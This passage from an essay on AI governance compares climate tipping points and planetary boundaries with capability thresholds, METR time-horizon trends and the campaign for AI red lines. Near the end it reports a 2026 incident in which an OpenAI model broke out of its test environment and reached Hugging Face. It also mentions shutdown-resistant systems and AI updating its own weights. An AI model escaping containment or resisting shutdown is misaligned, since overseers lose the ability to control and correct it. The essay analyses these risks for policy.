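The lack of evidence from past shifts is an even bigger problem. The evidence for the carbon dioxide boundary covers 65 million years, while advanced AI has existed for only a few years and has not yet caused a social collapse that researchers could study. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly because people learned from accidents, but waiting for a collapse would be a bad plan because some AI accidents could be irreversible or global.

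Unlike Earth scientists, who have no second planet to experiment on, AI developers can test a model before releasing it, for example by giving volunteers a difficult task with and without its help. Such a trial can show how much the model helps one person do something dangerous, but not how a society will change over years of use, which anyone setting a Silicon Boundary would need to know.

### How much warning would a zone of uncertainty give?

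A zone of uncertainty can give people time to act. If they notice they have entered it, they can slow down before they reach the far side. The warning time is the width of the zone divided by the speed of change.

For carbon dioxide, the zone now runs from 350 to 450 ppm. The concentration is rising by about 2.5 ppm a year, and at that rate it would take 40 years to cross the zone. The rate is about right, since the rise from 387 ppm in 2009 to 426 ppm in 2026 averages 2.3 ppm a year and the yearly increase has grown over the decades. The concentration is already most of the way through the zone, and at 2.5 ppm a year it would cross the remaining 24 ppm in just under ten years.

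The best-known measure of AI ability that suits this calculation is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Length means how long a skilled person would need, and the model itself may finish a two-hour task in minutes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how the horizon is worked out. Researchers time people on a set of tasks, fit a curve to show how a model's success rate changes as tasks get longer, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

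Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. Now assume, purely for illustration, that danger begins at some time horizon and becomes severe at four times that horizon. Nobody has shown that such a zone exists. Because horizons grow by doubling, the warning time depends on the ratio between the top and the bottom of the zone:

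warning time = log₂(top ÷ bottom) × doubling time

A fourfold range is two doublings, so the warning time is 2 × 3.6 = 7.2 months.

A rough check supports the doubling time. The leading models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. However, the later figure comes from new and harder tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time.

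The fourfold range is a guess, so it is worth trying others.

| Assumed zone | Speed | Warning time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon dioxide, 350 to 450 ppm | 2.5 ppm a year | 40 years |
| AI, fourfold range | Doubling every 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| AI, fourfold range | Doubling every 7 months, the trend measured in early 2025 | 14 months |
| AI, tenfold range | Doubling every 3.6 months | 12 months |
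| AI, hundredfold range | Doubling every 3.6 months | 24 months |

Even a hundredfold zone gives only two years of warning, so the short warning time depends less on the width chosen than on whether the time horizon is a good measure of danger. There is reason to doubt that it is. In the same reanalysis, a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the differences between people, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, a fivefold span that is wider than the assumed zone.

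Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly exceed what AI achieves in real work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own research. He adds that OpenAI's figure has grown much more slowly than the extrapolations predict. If the danger depends on messy, real-world tasks, people would have more than 7.2 months of warning.

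They would have less if progress continued to accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to AI research. Any laboratory with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide, but outsiders can't fully check METR's findings. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

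### Putting the limit at the safe end

Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds with margins of safety, and prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds now to precise ones later. They acknowledge that estimates for rare or new disasters may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. Rockström's group faced the same problem with carbon dioxide and set the boundary at the bottom of the range.

The size of the margin should depend on how quickly people can respond. A year's delay adds only 2.5 ppm of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, but AI time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year at the current rate. A government that needed a year to agree on a halt and enforce it would therefore have to set the limit at a tenth of the dangerous level. If developers had prepared a halt in advance and could carry it out within a month, the limit could be about 80% of that level.

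An early limit would also stop many harmless and useful systems. A faster response would allow a looser limit at the same level of safety, so developers who want fewer restrictions have a good reason to make their systems easy to halt.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus among experts on how to justify any specific threshold. Researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI ran the survey in autumn 2024, and 166 experts responded to some or all of its 98 statements. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that compute alone should not decide whether a risk is acceptable. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have made respondents appear to favour thresholds more than they did.

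The respondents also worried about conflicts of interest. An AI company that sets its own limit is deciding when to stop selling its product. This was a smaller problem for planetary boundaries because Rockström's group had no product to sell.

### Is there a threshold to find?

A margin of safety is normally a distance from some danger. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two paths to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline humanity could not recover from.

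On the "decisive" path, an extremely capable system causes an abrupt disaster, perhaps by pursuing a badly chosen goal and taking resources that people need. A capability threshold suits this path because the danger comes from one system, which developers can test before they release it.

AI's contribution to AI research could create a real tipping point on the way to catastrophe. Like the melting of Greenland's ice, AI progress could become self-sustaining if each improvement in AI research led to another at least as large. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. A doubling of the pace does not show that progress has passed the tipping point, and self-sustaining progress would not itself be a catastrophe. But developers could at least try to measure how strongly each improvement contributes to the next.

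On the "accumulative" path, smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 in which AI has damaged public debate, computer security, privacy, employment and rights. Some of these harms reinforce themselves, as when governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. She compares this to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total is dangerous.

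Limits on individual models would not prevent a collapse caused by accumulated harm, because every model could pass its own test while the total harm grew. A government would need to limit the total. Scientists can convert greenhouse gas emissions from different sources into a common unit, but nobody has one for deepfakes, lost jobs and surveillance. The point of collapse would also move as society became weaker or stronger. Thomä and Caldecott expect the same of Silicon Boundaries. Kasirzadeh suggests that people could set critical thresholds using risk assessments, historical trends, expert consensus and regular monitoring, but leaves evaluating those thresholds to other work.

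Her scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows that this path is coherent but not that it is likely. Even so, the Berkeley group has moved in this direction. Its November 2024 draft focused on dangerous capabilities, but the final version also covers discrimination and economic disruption. The group judges that the most likely insidious harms will come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical fields.

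### Setting a limit without a known threshold

Ecologists have already argued about whether a limit makes sense when nobody has found a threshold. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018), in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, called the idea of a safe operating space for biodiversity vague and said it encouraged harmful policies. They objected that a critical global extinction rate has no workable definition. The rate jumps briefly whenever the last member of a species dies, and they saw no reason why that should cause the planet to collapse. They also feared that people would decide "ecological ignorance is bliss, if human actions remain within limits" and stop trying to understand ecosystems.

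Rockström, Richardson and Steffen responded in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017), after the article had appeared online. They said they had never claimed a global tipping point for biodiversity, and that most of the nine processes are assumed not to have one. Biodiversity has a boundary because living things help regulate the whole Earth system. They also rejected the idea that a limit makes people complacent. The world crossed the ozone boundary in the late 1980s, returned to the safe side by phasing out the chemicals responsible, and has stayed there.

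Montoya, Donohue and Pimm then shifted their criticism to measurement in *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary*. The label on the biodiversity boundary had changed from extinction rate to genetic diversity, which nobody can currently measure across the planet, and they could find no clear units for the updated version. In their final reply, *A doubly frustrating exchange*, Rockström, Richardson and Steffen (2018) pointed to a 2015 paper that lists a control variable, a boundary and a zone of uncertainty for each process.

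Rockström's side has the better argument about tipping points, because a limit can be sensible even where harm rises steadily, as with speed limits for cars. Montoya's side has a stronger case on measurement. One version of the biodiversity boundary lies between 30% and 90% of the original number of individuals in an ecosystem, a range that *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* describes as of limited use for policy. The dispute has continued, and Pimm, Davies and Gittleman argue in *Science Advances* that the changing biodiversity boundaries are misleading and will harm conservation.

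If Rockström's position were applied to AI, governments could set precautionary limits now, without first proving that a tipping point exists. They would still need to say what they were measuring and how much risk they accepted. A capability threshold could meet that standard if developers replaced words such as "severe" with test results. Most of the 45 Silicon Boundaries have no units, so they could not meet it yet.

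Montoya's position would support rules for specific harms, such as fraud or unsafe medical advice, rather than one limit for AI as a whole. It would also be a reason not to treat everything below a limit as safe. A model trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ operations can be almost as dangerous as one trained with slightly more, and a regulator who looks only at compute would miss that danger.

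## Do warnings about thresholds lead governments to act?

The climate scientists who adopted the phrase "tipping point" in the 2000s hoped it would make governments cut emissions faster. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, argue that it confuses people and gives them little reason to act. They object to the label, but agree that losing an ice sheet would be grave and that the world should cut emissions urgently.

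### The case against "tipping points"

Most people think of a tipping point as both sudden and self-sustaining. The loss of an ice sheet is self-sustaining but takes far longer than a human lifetime, and researchers now also apply the term to migration, food waste and electric car sales. Kopp and colleagues doubt that one idea can explain all of these.

Some tipping elements may not have a single threshold. In some climate models, the Atlantic overturning circulation collapses in one run and survives in another with the same emissions. If the real circulation behaves like that, research will not find an exact temperature at which it tips.

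People also mistake policy targets for properties of the climate. Governments negotiated the 1.5°C goal, but interviews and surveys from 2017 suggest that many participants in the climate talks confused such targets with tipping points. Kopp and colleagues feared that this mistake could lead to reckless geoengineering to stay below 1.5°C, or to despair once the world passed it. Scientists could also lose credibility if the world passed the target and no obvious catastrophe followed.

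2024 was the first full year above 1.5°C. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner recalls that many people had come to see the target as a cliff edge, and that the movement had to explain hastily that it had not lost. This is one person's recollection, but it fits what Kopp's group feared.

The evidence on whether warnings about tipping points prompt action is mostly indirect. Psychological research suggests that people prepare for threats that seem certain and close, and democracies tend to change policy after a visible crisis. Floods and heatwaves are such crises, but a tipping point is hard to recognise even while it is happening.

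Few studies have tested this directly. A survey found that the British public knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and had more doubts that society could respond to them. In an experiment, people told about tipping points and people told about gradual climate change did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was. That result counts against both the hope that tipping points motivate people and the fear that they paralyse them. Kopp and colleagues present the link between talk of tipping points and "doomism" as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

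### Positive tipping points

Lenton and his colleagues have long proposed a remedy along with their warnings. In 2007 he and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber argued that climate policy should tip the economy into a low-carbon state. A positive tipping point is one where a small intervention sets off beneficial change that reinforces itself. For example, as more people buy electric cars, manufacturers learn to make them more cheaply, so more people buy them.

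This answers part of the objection by giving governments something to do, such as subsidising a technology until it can compete. Kopp's group agrees that rapid social change is worth studying. But it sees no benefit in covering electric cars and ice sheets with one theory, and suggests calling opportunities for such change "leverage points".

Kopp and colleagues also propose a useful test for governing by tipping points, which is to name what a government would do if it knew that one was close, but not otherwise. For most climate tipping points, they find no options beyond faster emission cuts and geoengineering. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, which Lenton led, offers a partial answer by asking governments to keep any overshoot of 1.5°C as small and as short as possible. A temperature target alone doesn't specify how long the world may stay above it, which matters for slow systems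 such as ice sheets.

### Why uncertainty undermines cooperation

Governments that take a threshold seriously may still fail to act, because each would prefer that the others act instead. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played a game in groups of ten without knowing it was about climate.

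Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips and another €20 in reserve. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each of the ten players received €0.05 for every chip the group bought. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and each pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

Ten groups played this version. Other groups played with an unknown loss (between €10 and €20), an unknown threshold (between 100 and 200 chips), or both. A spinning wheel determined the unknown values after the players had bought their chips.

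| What was unknown | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players who did not know the threshold promised more than the others and then bought about half as much. Both failures with a known threshold happened because one person bought far fewer chips than promised.

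When the threshold is known, keeping the promise is in each player's own interest. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, wrote that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement". If everyone buys 15 chips, each pays €6 and the group just reaches the threshold of 150. A player who bought none would save €6 but lose €15, because the group would fall short.

When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the ordinary payment adds €0.05, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together. If they bought all 200 chips, each would finish with €30, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. Yet each player does better by leaving the expensive chips to the others, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

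The threshold need not be known exactly. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed when uncertainty was below a "dividing line" and fail when it was above, and players' behaviour in this later experiment strongly supported the prediction. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, the line would lie at a range about 16 chips wide, the point at which one more chip is worth about €1 to the player who buys it. The actual range in that game was 100 chips. Scientists could therefore narrow a range a great deal without helping cooperation at all, until they crossed that line.

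A warning about an uncertain threshold can still help. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change*, compared a game with an uncertain threshold to one with no threshold. Players contributed more when there was a threshold, though the increase might not be enough to keep them from crossing it.

Climate negotiations have followed a similar pattern. In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, governments recognised a limit of 2°C and then made pledges that virtually guaranteed they would miss it. But the students played once, for small sums, while governments meet every year and can revise their promises.

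### What the games imply for AI

AI most resembles the game with an unknown threshold, but it is harder in one way, because the students knew the odds of where the threshold lay. Nobody can give reliable odds for where AI becomes dangerous, and some people doubt that a threshold exists. The experiments suggest that governments would readily agree to keep AI under control, then do less than they promised.

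A larger loss could change that. If the players had stood to lose about €95 each, the expensive chips would have been worth buying even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. A government that believed AI might kill its whole population could have a similar reason to restrain its own developers, whatever other countries did. However, every chip in the game counted, no matter who bought it, whereas a country that stops its developers achieves only a short delay if a rival reaches the same capability a few months later.

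Governments could also agree on a clearly defined limit for AI, such as a score on a test of hacking ability. But a known threshold worked in the game because every player automatically lost €15 if it was crossed. Crossing an agreed limit for AI might carry no automatic penalty, so governments would have to impose one. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which made joining worthwhile by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. An AI treaty could similarly restrict non-members' access to advanced computer chips.

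### Who may set a safe level?

Whoever sets a limit decides how much risk other people must bear. *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework* (Biermann and Kim, 2020) examined who made that decision for the 2009 planetary boundaries. Almost all of the 29 researchers who set them were natural scientists, and they did not systematically ask governments or civil society for their views. They acknowledged that a "safe" distance depends on value judgements, but made those judgements themselves.

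Biermann and Kim argue that calling a limit a boundary shifts power from politicians to experts. When a legislature sets a target for pollution in a river, it can weigh clean water against other needs. If scientists present the same number as a natural boundary, politicians can only enforce it. This matters little for ozone, because hardly anyone objected to restoring the ozone layer. The land boundary is more contentious. Its 2015 version requires the world to keep at least 75% of its original forest, which puts the burden on countries that still have forests, while many European countries cleared theirs centuries ago.

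Åsa Persson, one of the original 29 researchers, and Jonathan Pickering have since proposed that experts and the public discuss the boundaries while governments negotiate targets. Biermann and Kim think it is not yet clear whether that would be democratic enough. They see boundaries as most useful for drawing attention to neglected problems, such as nitrogen pollution. They note that governments already had an effective treaty on ozone two decades before anyone proposed a boundary for it.

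A ceiling on AI capability could draw the same complaint as the forest boundary. If the leading countries set it at the level they had already reached, they would keep their lead and deny other countries the chance to catch up. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

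### The campaign for AI red lines

A red line is an outright ban on a use or behaviour of AI. In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. They urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed at the start, and the number has since passed 300.

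The organisers offer examples, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on building systems that nobody can shut down immediately. They do not endorse any particular line and leave the wording to scientists and diplomats. The steps they suggested for 2026 were more modest than their main demand. They proposed either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing countries launching treaty talks.

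The Call itself does not mention climate change. The launch announcement, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), cites agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. The campaign's website adds treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and landmines, and its main environmental example is the Montreal Protocol. These precedents suit a campaign for bans because most of them prohibit something specific, while climate treaties try to reduce emissions that every country produces.

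In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries worked on possible lines at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and law that met in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes seven areas they discussed:

- large-scale manipulation and children's safety
- loss of control
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyberattacks
- control of critical infrastructure
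- autonomous weapons
- human rights and justice

Some proposals were precise. One would forbid AI systems to update their own weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) while running, and another would let AI recommend actions on a power grid but never carry them out without a person. The participants broadly preferred to build such rules into procurement, sector regulation and existing treaties instead of waiting for an ambitious new treaty. Many warned that red lines would be purely symbolic if nobody could verify compliance.

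### What governments have done

With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement that the campaign asked for. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks. Even if they do, it will come almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

Some governments want to go further. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). But the same week President Trump told the UN that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026). An agreement without the United States would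 leave out many of the leading developers.

Existing red lines mostly concern how people use AI. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Since February 2025 the EU has banned practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out that none of the EU's bans limits a system's capabilities.

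Kopp and colleagues would expect visible incidents to move governments more than abstract thresholds, and there have been some in 2026. In July OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fifteen US state attorneys general demanded that evidence of the incident be kept. In September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said that AI that escapes its testing environment "is AI that is too powerful".

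*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, doubts that incidents are enough to bring about change. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not produce change on the scale of the problem. After the Hugging Face incident, some people replied that the model's guardrails had been deliberately switched off for the test, and news coverage moved to other subjects. The essay draws on the writer Roman Krznaric's argument that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas that are ready to use. AI safety has ideas and incidents, but no broad movement yet. Its advocates may also be emphasising the wrong fears. In an Anthropic survey, 64% of people worried about losing jobs and 27% about AI that pursues its own goals.

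### When lines pass unnoticed

By the time Türk said which AI was too powerful, an AI system had already crossed his line. Critics of red lines see a pattern in which people name a line in advance, then argue over whether a new model has really crossed it. Researchers have had this argument about whether AI can replicate itself. Some early proposals would have forbidden AI to act on the internet by itself, an ability that is now a selling point. Each line crossed without consequences may also make the next one easier to ignore.

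Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 shows how this can happen. The model did so well on most of the automated tests of its ability to do AI research that they could no longer show it was below the company's threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on asking 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five said this was likely or already possible. The company went back to those five, concluded that they had misread the question or changed their minds, and reported that none of the 16 believed it. That conclusion may well have been right, but the company did not go back to the other 11, whose answers were more convenient for it.

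Supporters of red lines reply that crossed lines show a need for more enforcement. Some would write the lines as rules for developers, stating which tests they must run and when they must stop, so that the lines take effect before an accident. The Future Society suggests using incident reports to refine the lines, and holding companies to the limits they have already published. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires it to "halt further development" at a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. This passes the test Kopp and colleagues set for tipping points, because it specifies an action that depends on reaching the threshold.

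The Athens participants conceded that some lines would be arbitrary. For example, AI already helps to improve AI, and the process is continuous, so no point is an obvious place to stop. The legal age for buying alcohol is arbitrary too, but shops respect it because they can lose their licence.
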